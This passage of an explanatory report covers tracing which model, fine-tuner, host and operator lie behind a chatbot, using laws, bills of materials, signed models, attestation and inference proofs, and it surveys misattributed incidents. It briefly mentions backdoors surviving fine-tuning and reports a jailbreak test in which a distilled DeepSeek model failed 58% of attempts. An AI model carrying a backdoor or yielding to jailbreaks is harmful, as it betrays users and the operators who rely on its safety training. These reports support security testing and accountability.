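Article 53 deals with models. Northlight must keep technical documentation for regulators and give other documentation to companies that want to build Larch into their products. Annex XII of the Act lists what those companies should receive, including:

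- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable-use policy
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the types and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- information about the training data, including where it came from

Hollis would therefore have a right to learn a good deal about Larch, but its customers would not. The Annex doesn't expressly require developers to disclose which earlier models theirs was built from. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An investigator can usually read about open-source models in the files published with their weights.

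EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, a company that has modified an existing general-purpose model is expected to name that model. The summary is the EU document most likely to reveal a fine-tune's base model, but it exists only if the company that did the fine-tuning counts as a provider.

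Under the Act's original timetable, the model documentation rules in Article 53 applied from 2 August 2025, and Article 50, which includes the chatbot notice, from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market had two more years to comply with Article 53. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems and giving existing products longer to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose changing the dates for the chatbot notice or the model documentation. It is still worth checking the current consolidated text before relying on a deadline.

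The Act also creates a public database, mainly for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. A gardening chatbot wouldn't normally appear there. Each entry describes the system and its provider but doesn't have to name a base model.

Older EU laws are often better for identifying the companies. The E-Commerce Directive requires an online service established in the EU to show its name, address, email address and any company registration number. This should identify Fern's operator, unless the site breaks the law or the details belong to a shell company.

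The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can help a user find the host. Users can ask an operator who has received their personal data, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the operator must name the recipients unless it can't identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Hollis's privacy policy might say only "service providers", but a customer who asked should learn Cumulo's name, normally within a month. The answer wouldn't include Northlight, because it only published Larch's weights and never receives Fern's conversations.

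### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself. Its indicative test compares the computation used for the modification, M, with that used to train the original model, B. The company counts as a provider if

M > B/3.

Press reports often give the base model's share of the total, B/(B + M), instead. At the threshold, M is B/3 and the base's share is

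B/(B + B/3) = 3/4.

So the company passes the test if the base accounts for less than 75% of the total.

If Kimi accounted for a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2, as a Cursor vice president's figure suggests, then B/(B + M) = 1/4 and M = 3B, which is nine times the threshold. The figure was rough, but even if the base had accounted for half of the total, M would still be three times the threshold. Cursor would also exceed the threshold under The Decoder's version, in which the base was a quarter of the pretraining, provided that Cursor did the remaining three-quarters.

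Other conditions matter more here. The original must be a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, a model is normally presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow task doesn't qualify. Kimi K2.5 very probably does. Cursor might argue that Composer 2 is too specialised because it is a coding model, but that argument looks weak to the extent that the model follows instructions in ordinary language and handles many kinds of software work.

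Cursor must also have placed the model on the EU market. Under the Act, a company can do this by building the model into a product it sells there, without publishing the weights.

It is also somewhat unclear which computation to count. The Act's recitals count pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as training compute. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts at tasks, which contribute directly to training. But if the vice president's figure also included abandoned experiments or tests of finished models, the ratio would be lower than three.

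The one-third figure is the Commission's proxy for a significant change in a model, and only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If Cursor counts as a provider, its duties cover only the modification. It would have to document its own training and publish a summary, which should name Kimi K2.5 under the template.

Suppose Northlight used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Larch, and Tessel used 2 × 10²¹ to fine-tune it on gardeners' answers. The threshold would be a third of Northlight's figure, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is more than 600 times what Tessel used. If Tessel couldn't find out or estimate Northlight's figure, the threshold under the guidelines would instead be a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², assuming that Larch doesn't pose systemic risk. Tessel would be well below that too, so it wouldn't have to publish a summary, and Hollis could learn about Tessel's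 training only through the contract between them.

Most fine-tunes are probably closer to Tessel's than to Cursor's. An outsider can rarely apply the test anyway, because companies seldom publish both figures.

### State laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and that the other nine take effect in 2027.

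All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Some require the AI notice only at the start, while others require it to be repeated during a long conversation. Washington's law also requires operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human. Tobey and colleagues don't mention a duty to name the model in any of the laws.

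These laws wouldn't cover many branded chatbots. All except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, so Fern might well be exempt in eleven of the twelve states. Where a law does apply, a published crisis procedure can still help to identify the operator, since some states require operators to post one on their websites.

Pending bills seem to have the same priorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It sorts the provisions of the more advanced bills into categories such as regular disclosures, independent audits and transparency reports, but has no category for naming a model. A bill could still require this, but the requirement can't be common.

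### California's laws for developers

California has separate laws for companies that build AI. The one closest to Tessel's work is AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. The law also treats anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, and fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification.

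If Fern were available in California, Tessel or Hollis might therefore have to publish a description of the gardeners' answers. That description would be better evidence of the fine-tune than anything an investigator could infer from Fern's replies. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to name the base model, although a helpful developer might link to Northlight's summary in its own.

SB 53, which took effect at the same time, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When their developers release a new or substantially changed model, they must publish a report that includes its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. An investigator can use these reports to keep a list of candidate models up to date. The law doesn't make a company like Hollis reveal which of these models it uses.

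A third law, SB 942, comes closer to requiring companies to name their software, but it covers only images, video and audio, not a chatbot's written answers. It applies to makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in each file with the company's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. Lawmakers postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026. If the chatbot also makes pictures, an investigator could check one for the disclosure, though the system named there may not be the model that writes the text.

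### The bill on foundation models

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some companies to identify the model they built theirs on. Don Beyer introduced it with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs on 26 March 2026. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules on what companies must disclose about large models.

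Under Section 2(d), a covered company whose model is "derived from or built upon" another covered model, including through an API, would have to publish a link to the base model's disclosure page. It would also have to report any significant change, retraining or adaptation it made. The public could then identify the base model and learn something about the fine-tune.

The clause has large gaps, however. It requires the link only if the base model complies with the rules, so companies wouldn't have to link to a base model whose developer had published nothing. The bill also exempts fully open-source models but doesn't define "fully open-source". If the FTC decided that Kimi K2.5 qualified, Cursor might have no disclosure page to link to, and the clause might not cover the most prominent recent case of an unnamed base model.

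It's also unclear how many operators the bill would cover. It would cover any company that offers a foundation model that has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or could pose a significant risk. The user count includes people who reach the model through other companies. Read literally, the bill could cover Hollis if Larch were popular enough, even if Fern had only a few thousand users. The FTC would have to settle this in its rules.

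The bill would let companies redact information for reasons such as security or compliance with federal law, but they would have to justify each redaction. Commercial secrecy wouldn't be a separate ground. The FTC would have a year after enactment to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later, so even quick passage wouldn't help with a current investigation.

### False claims about a model

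Operators in the United States mostly don't have to disclose details about their models, but they can't lie to customers about them. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices.

A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and knowingly supplies a small open-weight model would be a fairly clear case of deception, because the customer is paying for GPT-5. A claim about how a company trained its model can also be deceptive. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had said the tool was trained on a wide range of writing and was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model worked effectively only on academic writing and was 53% accurate in a test on general text.

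An omission is harder to challenge than a false statement. To call Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 deceptive because it didn't mention Kimi, a regulator would need to show that the post misled reasonable customers, for example into thinking Cursor had built the model from scratch, and that the truth would have affected their decisions. A company worried about Chinese software might well have cared, but a programmer interested only in speed and price might not have.

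The exact wording of an operator's claims therefore matters. A regulator can test a specific claim such as "powered by Larch", which may be unlawful if false, but has little to test in a vague phrase such as "our most advanced AI".

### Powers to demand records

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order a company to answer written questions without first accusing it of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI as part of a study of companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers.

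In the orders, the FTC asked the companies how they process users' messages and generate replies, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm and what they do with personal information. A full answer about how they generate replies could identify an outside supplier. Snap, for instance, launched its My AI chatbot in 2023 on OpenAI's technology. But the public may never see the answers. The FTC can publish a general report on such a study, but the law stops it from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If the FTC suspects a violation, it can instead issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

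The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from the developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Under the original timetable, the Commission can fine these developers from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities that supervise products can ask companies for information about their supply chains, and data protection authorities can demand any information they need to investigate how personal data is handled. In China, the Interim Measures require operators to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection.

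A regulator investigating Fern would probably need to question several companies. Hollis has the system prompt and its contracts, but it knows only what Cumulo has told it about the model Cumulo hosts. Cumulo has the server logs, and Tessel has the training records that link its fine-tune to Larch. The regulator should ask for every model used between specific dates, including backups. Otherwise, Hollis could truthfully name the current model and leave out the one that gave the disputed answer.

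These powers are weakest against the services that seem most likely to cheat. Regulators need to know whom to send an order to, but most of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues found gave no verifiable company name, and a reseller abroad may ignore an order anyway. Regulators may learn more from payment companies, or from the developers whose models a reseller claims to sell, since a developer can check whether an account bought roughly as much usage as the reseller sold.

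Journalists and researchers can't compel a private company to answer, though they can use court filings if somebody sues it. But if a US federal agency runs the chatbot, anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. They could ask the General Services Administration for the contracts and technical documents for America.gov, including any mention of Qwen. They could also ask the National Archives for records showing which version of Qwen the Federal Register's search tool used and who hosted it. Agencies can withhold confidential business information and often take months to reply, so it helps to file early and ask for specific documents.

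## Supply-chain records and technical proof of what ran

A regulator who questions Hollis, Tessel and Cumulo will get answers faster if those companies already keep a list of Fern's parts. Several governments and researchers want companies to keep such lists routinely. These lists only record what the companies claim, so other researchers are working on technical proof of which model produced an answer.

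### A bill of materials for Fern

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a program's components and suppliers. Security teams use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has sections for AI models and datasets, but *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) found that few tools could fill them in automatically.

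In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on what an AIBOM should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 fields in seven groups, none of them mandatory. Hollis might fill in some of them like this:

| G7 field | Hollis's entry | Where Hollis got it |
|---|---|---|
| System producer | Hollis | Own records |
| System version and date | Fern 3.2, 1 December 2026 | Own records |
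| Model name and version | Tessel Garden 1.4 | Tessel |
| Model producer | Northlight (original training), Tessel (fine-tuning) | Tessel |
| Model description, including lineage | Gardening model, fine-tuned from Larch | Tessel |
| Model hash | A 64-character code computed from the weights | Tessel |
| System data flow | Fern app to Hollis's server to Cumulo's API, and back | Own records |
| Dataset provenance | Gardeners' answers; Larch's training data unknown | Tessel |

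With this record, an investigator could identify Fern's base model, fine-tune and operator in a minute. The host is harder to find because the G7 list has no separate field for it, so Cumulo appears only in the data flow. The list also has no field for the system prompt. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for a US security think tank, proposes a shorter list that separates a model's supplier from its origin. With that list, Hollis could enter Cumulo as the supplier, Tessel as the origin and Larch as the lineage.

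Hollis copied most of the entries about the model from Tessel and can't check them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partner agencies in July 2026, at least makes gaps easier to interpret. Under it, a record's author should mark each missing entry as unknown or withheld. If Hollis marks Larch's training data as unknown, the investigator should ask Northlight, whereas "withheld" means that Hollis has the answer. The author can also sign the record, which shows that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was accurate.

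### Records on model-sharing sites

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has a field for the model that an upload is based on. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader fills it in, and that the site can infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a merge or a quantised copy. An investigator can also list every model whose uploader named Larch as its base, but Tessel's private fine-tune wouldn't be among them.

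*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the base-model field filled in for only 29.6% of 1.9 million models. Some of the others have no base model to name, so this doesn't mean that 70% of fine-tunes hide their origin. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models and 31.4% of those who reuse them had managed to trace a model's lineage. Undocumented base models were an obstacle for 40.0% and 45.3% respectively. Both groups mostly checked a base model by reading the site's labels, so one wrong label could spread through several generations of fine-tunes.

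Automatically generated AIBOMs inherit these gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers AIBOMs generated for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Their average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every record had a name and version, and nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Datasets appeared in 39% of the records. No record had an entry for intended use, although Hugging Face asks uploaders to describe it. The score partly reflects the generator's limits, since it probably misses some information that a human reader would find.

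### Maps of the supply chain

*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) was an early public attempt to link datasets, models and the applications built on them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues built a much larger map of relationships between companies. Their software searches the web month by month, and a language model extracts statements about who supplies, funds or owns whom. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, and each entry links to its source.

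An investigator could search the map for Hollis and perhaps find a forgotten press release about Tessel. But the map connects organisations, not products, so a link between OpenAI and Hollis wouldn't show that Fern uses an OpenAI model. It also omits private deals. Coverage is best around the 36 model companies where the searches started. Moonshot and Zhipu, which make Kimi and GLM, were not among them, so the map may miss more of the products built on those models.

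In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) trace the ancestry of models instead. They manually reviewed technical publications for 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps removed from the finished model. Each dependency has one of 13 labels, which distinguish, for example, a model built from another's weights from one trained on another's outputs. The maps don't extend to consumer products, so an investigator couldn't use one to connect Fern to Larch, but could use one to look further upstream after making that connection.

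Developers publish less than these projects need. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average in December 2025 was 41, down 17 points in a year, though several indicators had also become stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The index rates developers, so even a perfect score for Northlight would not mean that Hollis names Larch.

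### Should operators name the model in public?

The public may never see an AIBOM, because CISA's guidance allows companies to restrict access to it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest first requiring companies to keep an internal inventory and answer specific questions. For example, a customer could ask whether Fern uses a model from a particular country without receiving the whole record. They want users to have the information eventually, but they warn that if governments require AIBOMs before agreeing on the contents, suppliers will have to prepare the same data differently for each customer, and industry will probably fight the rules.

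The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does. Hong and colleagues want transparency rules to cover the models and data behind a model, which would go further than naming the base model. China already requires many apps to display a model's name, so public naming is at least workable at scale.

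Trade secrecy is the main reason for withholding information. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as secrets. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Tessel's training recipe private, but a weaker one for withholding the name "Larch", since outsiders can often identify a base model anyway, as they did within hours with Composer 2. Hollis might still have a commercial reason to hide its supplier from rivals.

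A confidential register would deal with that concern. Hollis would give a regulator the names of its models and suppliers, and Fern would display only a registration number. After an incident, the regulator could look up the number without first having to find Cumulo. But journalists and researchers, who have found several undisclosed models, would learn nothing. A compromise would be to publish the base model's name and keep the contracts, prompt and training details in the register.

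Publishing the base model's name could also help attackers. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors planted in Qwen and Llama models survived fine-tuning, so someone who knew that Fern came from Larch would know which weaknesses to try. But attackers can also run identification tests, which often need only a handful of questions. Secrecy offers more protection to chatbots with very restrictive prompts, because the tests are much less accurate on them. Withholding the name also leaves customers unable to tell when a newly reported flaw in Larch affects Fern.

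Small companies would have more trouble than large ones filling in 50 fields. Hollis could complete the first few rows of its table in an afternoon, but it has no staff to investigate Larch's training data. It shouldn't need to if Northlight supplies a record for Larch that Hollis can link to. CISA's guidance allows such links, and "unknown" is an acceptable answer when a supplier refuses to help.

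### Records that go out of date

Fern's record from 1 December would be wrong on the evening of 4 December if Cumulo had an outage and sent questions to a backup model. CISA recommends a new record for every version but acknowledges that this could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient because cloud services change so often. Friedman and Leiserson also caution that an AIBOM can't capture a system's state at a particular moment.

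A version log would fill that gap. For each answer, Hollis's server could save the time, a request number, the host, the hash of the model and the version of the system prompt. If each entry took 200 bytes and Fern answered 100,000 questions a day, the log would grow by 20 megabytes a day, or about 7 gigabytes a year, which even a seed merchant could easily store. The log needn't contain what customers wrote. If a customer complained about an answer, Hollis could use the request number to find the model that produced it, even if it was a backup that ran for only ten minutes.

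Hollis could prevent anyone, including itself, from quietly rewriting the log by publishing a hash of each day's entries. The hash wouldn't show that the entries were true when Hollis wrote them, because Hollis would be relying on Cumulo to name the model, and Cumulo could give any name.

### Signed model files

Model signing makes the label harder to fake. Tessel computes a hash of its weights, using a function such as SHA-256, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from Tessel and that nobody has altered it. The AIBOM design in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) identifies models by this kind of hash. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a standard tool for signing models, with support from Google and Nvidia.

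The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so Tessel can sign it without exposing trade secrets. But if Cumulo stores the weights at lower precision or converts them to another file format, the hash no longer matches, even if the model's answers barely change. Tessel would therefore need to sign each approved version separately.

A valid signature proves that a model file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that a chatbot runs that model. Cumulo could download Tessel's signed file, check it, and then run a cheaper model.

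### One attested answer, step by step

Attestation connects the file to the computer that runs it. It relies on secure hardware, meaning a processor and graphics card that seal off part of their memory so that even the machine's owner normally can't read or change it. Suppose Cumulo uses such a machine for Fern.

1. Tessel computes the hash of its weights, h, and signs it. Cumulo publishes the code of its serving software, which contains h and refuses to load weights with any other hash.
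2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is called the measurement, m. Cumulo can't swap the model without changing h in the software, and that would change m.
3. The software creates a private key, which never leaves the sealed memory, and a matching public key, pk.
4. Hollis's server sends a random number, r. The hardware returns a report containing m, r and pk, signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
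5. Hollis's server checks the signature, confirms that r is the number it just sent (so the report isn't an old one), and compares m with m*, the value that anyone can calculate from the published software.
6. A customer asks why tomato leaves curl. The software runs the model on the full input, x, and signs the answer, y, together with a hash of x.

Hollis accepts the answer as the fine-tune's only if

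report signature valid, r fresh, m = m*, and answer signature valid under pk.

If Hollis passes the report and signature on to the Fern app, the app can repeat most of these checks using its own random number. A customer might see a green tick, with the hash available to anyone who wants to compare it with Tessel's.

The customer can't check the hash of the input x, because x includes Hollis's hidden system prompt. Hollis could therefore have another model write the answer and instruct Tessel's model to repeat it word for word, and the signature would still be valid. Running Hollis's server in secure hardware as well would prevent this, provided that its published software showed how it assembles the input. Any filter that edits signed answers would also have to run there, or the signature would no longer match.

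Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising route to proof, but say it depends on hosts adopting it. It seems to slow models only modestly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the effect on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor in 2024 and found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for large models. Duck.ai already uses Tinfoil's sealed hardware, so the slowdown is evidently acceptable for some consumer chatbots.

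### What attestation leaves unproved

The hash h identifies Tessel's file but doesn't show how Tessel made it. Tessel could have started from a different base model or trained on another chatbot's answers, and every check above would still succeed. Erfan and colleagues describe two research tools that try to cover training too. AIBoMGen creates a signed record during training, and AICert uses secure hardware to tie a finished model to its training settings and the hashes of its data. A developer has to use such tools from the start, so they can't help with models that already exist.

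Secure hardware could, in principle, also help with those models. Tessel could load its private weights and Larch's public ones into a sealed machine that runs a published lineage test and releases only the score. A regulator would get strong evidence of descent, and Tessel would keep its weights secret.

Attestation also doesn't show that every customer gets the same service. Cumulo could keep one attested machine for customers who check and send everyone else's questions to a cheaper model. To prevent this, the app should refuse any answer without a valid report. Every copy of the app should also check that the software's measurement is in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Otherwise, Cumulo could prepare special software for particular customers. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service this way in 2024, and its devices send requests only to servers whose software appears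 in a public log.

Attestation relies on hardware that the host physically controls. *TEE.fail*, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that sign attestation reports on some Intel machines. A host with such a key could forge a report for a model it wasn't running. Attestation is therefore good protection against a careless host or a remote intruder, but weaker protection against a host willing to tamper with its own hardware.

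### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the hardware. Tessel or Cumulo first publishes a commitment, C, which fixes the weights, W, without revealing them. Along with each answer, Cumulo sends a mathematical proof that it knows weights W such that

C = Commit(W) and y = f(W, x, s),

where f is the model's calculation and s fixes the random choices it made while writing the answer. The person checking needs C, x, y, s and the proof, but not the weights. If Cumulo had used another model, it would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof.

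Creating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, one machine could prove about 96 runs a day. Newer systems may well be faster, but many consumer chatbots use much larger models. These proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, so the host has to prove a rounded version of the model, whose answers can differ slightly from the original's.

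Spot checks would make the cost more manageable. Cumulo would first commit to all of a day's answers, and an auditor would then choose k of them at random and demand proofs. If Cumulo had used another model for a share ε of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 10% and k = 30, the probability is about 96%, and one machine would need seven and a half hours to produce the proofs. Cumulo must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose, and the auditor must count a refusal to prove one as a failure. Unlike a statistical test of the answers, this audit would cover real customers' conversations, so Cumulo couldn't pass it by recognising test questions. The auditor would need either to see the chosen conversations or to receive proofs that also keep the input hidden.

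## Incidents blamed on the wrong model or company

News of an incident usually comes out long before anyone has server logs or a signed record of which model answered. Early reports therefore rely on the chatbot's brand, a company's description of its own product, or a guess. In the cases below, people named the wrong developer, described the wrong type of system, left out a company that was involved, or mistook one version of a model for another. People were still repeating some of these errors years after they were corrected.

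### A Belgian death and the wrong developer

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He had become very anxious about climate change, and according to his widow and the chat logs she shared, Eliza's replies encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Eliza was a character on Chai, an app made by Chai Research, a small Californian company.

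ChatGPT was four months old at the time and already the best-known chatbot. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) named the wrong product in its headline. *Incident 505* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes a translated excerpt from La Libre that also describes Eliza as using "ChatGPT technology". The mistake may have begun as a simplification. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reasonably described Chai's technology as similar to ChatGPT's, and a reporter summarising another's story can easily change "similar to" to "using".

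Other accounts named the right model early on. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* identified it as GPT-J, an open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, as did an editor's note in a follow-up interview in La Libre. De Standaard's reporters downloaded the app, contacted the company, and identified GPT-J's developer as EleutherAI, a research group with no connection to ChatGPT.

Vice interviewed Chai's co-founders for *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). They explained that Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J several times, partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. EleutherAI had developed GPT-J, the base model, and Chai fine-tuned it and operated the app.

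The Brussels Times corrected its article on 29 March, withdrawing the statement that OpenAI had developed the technology. But the corrected article still has a paragraph about OpenAI admitting that ChatGPT can give harmful answers, and its web address still contains "chatgpt". The copy without the correction notice quotes a government minister, Mathieu Michel, warning about the dangers of using ChatGPT, while the corrected version quotes him warning about artificial intelligence in general.

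The confusion also spread to reference works. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) is an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. In November 2026, it still described Eliza as "powered by GPT-J" in one paragraph and as a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" in the next.

*An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025), a journal article published more than two years after the death, makes a different mistake. It credits the Belgian man's Eliza to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a famous chatbot of that name in the 1960s and died in 2008. Weizenbaum's program mostly turned users' own words back on them. Searching for a chatbot by its character's name can easily cause this kind of error, so it is safer to search for the app and the company.

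### Tessa and the wrong type of system

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered it on its website, and a company called Cass ran the software. NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May 2023 after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

NEDA had recently announced that it would close its human helpline, and many people assumed it was replacing its staff with something like ChatGPT. A spokesperson told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that this was wrong and that Tessa was a "rule-based" program. Such a program chooses from replies that people wrote in advance. Gizmodo also described Tessa as separate from ChatGPT and older, since researchers had begun creating it in 2018 with a grant from NEDA. Even after the harmful advice became public, Fortune (2023) repeated a creator's description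 of Tessa as a chatbot with a limited number of responses.

That description was out of date. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team behind Tessa, told NPR (2023) that the version her team tested could use only prewritten replies. But Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the company had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI to Tessa in a 2022 "systems upgrade". According to Futurism, the original version went through a six-month clinical trial before its official launch in February 2022, and Cass added generative AI to all its products later that year.

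The people who suspected a system like ChatGPT were closer than NEDA to identifying the type of software. They may still have been wrong about the developer, because "generative AI" could mean a model from OpenAI, another laboratory or Cass itself. NEDA's chief executive told NPR that Cass had made the change without the charity's knowledge or approval. If so, the spokesperson was sincere, and asking NEDA again would have produced the same wrong answer.

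Asking the chatbot the same question in 20 new conversations might have caught the error. A chatbot with only prewritten replies should repeat a few fixed texts word for word, so 20 differently worded answers would be strong evidence that a language model was writing at least some of them. The investigator could also have asked for the list of approved replies and checked whether the dieting advice was on it. The clinical trial could not show whether a language model wrote the replies, because it tested the software before Cass altered it.

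### Kumma and the companies behind a toy

Kumma is a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues), which warned about toys with built-in chatbots. In the group's tests, Kumma discussed sexual topics in detail and explained how to find and light matches.

Kumma, FoloToy's toy bear, used an OpenAI model. The model wrote the answers, and FoloToy chose to put it in a product for children, so a report that mentioned only the bear or called it a ChatGPT toy would have left out one of the two companies. OpenAI confirmed its connection by cutting FoloToy off, and a spokesperson told NPR (2025), "We suspended this developer for violating our policies."

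In that sentence, "developer" means a customer who builds products with OpenAI's API. Anyone who copied the word into a form would have listed FoloToy as the developer, when it was the operator, and might have left out OpenAI.

The bear's model also changed soon after the tests. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma was now using a chatbot from Coze, a chatbot-building service owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The name Coze does not identify the new model. A regulator who bought a bear then and tested its answers might have found no trace of OpenAI and doubted the original report.

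FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a while, then resumed sales. In December, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG found that the bear no longer gave the answers about matches or sex. The improvement could have come from a different model, a stricter system prompt, a new filter or some combination of these, so it doesn't show which company's part had failed in November. PIRG also found that toy makers had generally added some protections beyond those of ordinary ChatGPT, but that these varied in effectiveness. That makes it hard to blame only the model or only the toy.

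### Safety results for the wrong version

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters, along with several much smaller "distilled" models. One of these has "DeepSeek-R1" in its name, but its base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. DeepSeek trained that model further on answers from R1.

The security company Qualys tested this small model and published the results at the end of the month. Bachwani (2025), in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, introduced them as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model". A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, Qualys tried 18 kinds of jailbreak in 885 attempts, and the model failed 58%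 of them. That article and Ahmed's *DeepSeek-R1 LLM Fails Over Half of Jailbreak Attacks in Security Analysis* both identify the model as the Llama 8B version in the text but not in the headline. A reader who saw only the headlines would have applied the result to a model with about 84 times as many parameters.

With 885 attempts, the margin of error for the small model is about three percentage points if the attempts were independent. The result doesn't show whether the full R1 would fail more or less often, because the two models differ in size, base model and training. It isn't an estimate for DeepSeek's app either, because the app added its own instructions and filters.

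The result was still useful to companies that planned to run the small model themselves. Qualys could have prevented the confusion by using the full name, "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B", in its headline and summary. A published safety test should also identify the host, the precision of the weights and any system prompt, since each can change the answers.

A similar mix-up in September 2026 involved ChatGPT's voice mode. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which a content creator known as Husk asked how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT kept answering three, though it had just spelled out all four. Earlier in the video, it had identified its underlying model as GPT-6, so viewers had good reason to think that OpenAI's newest model had miscounted.

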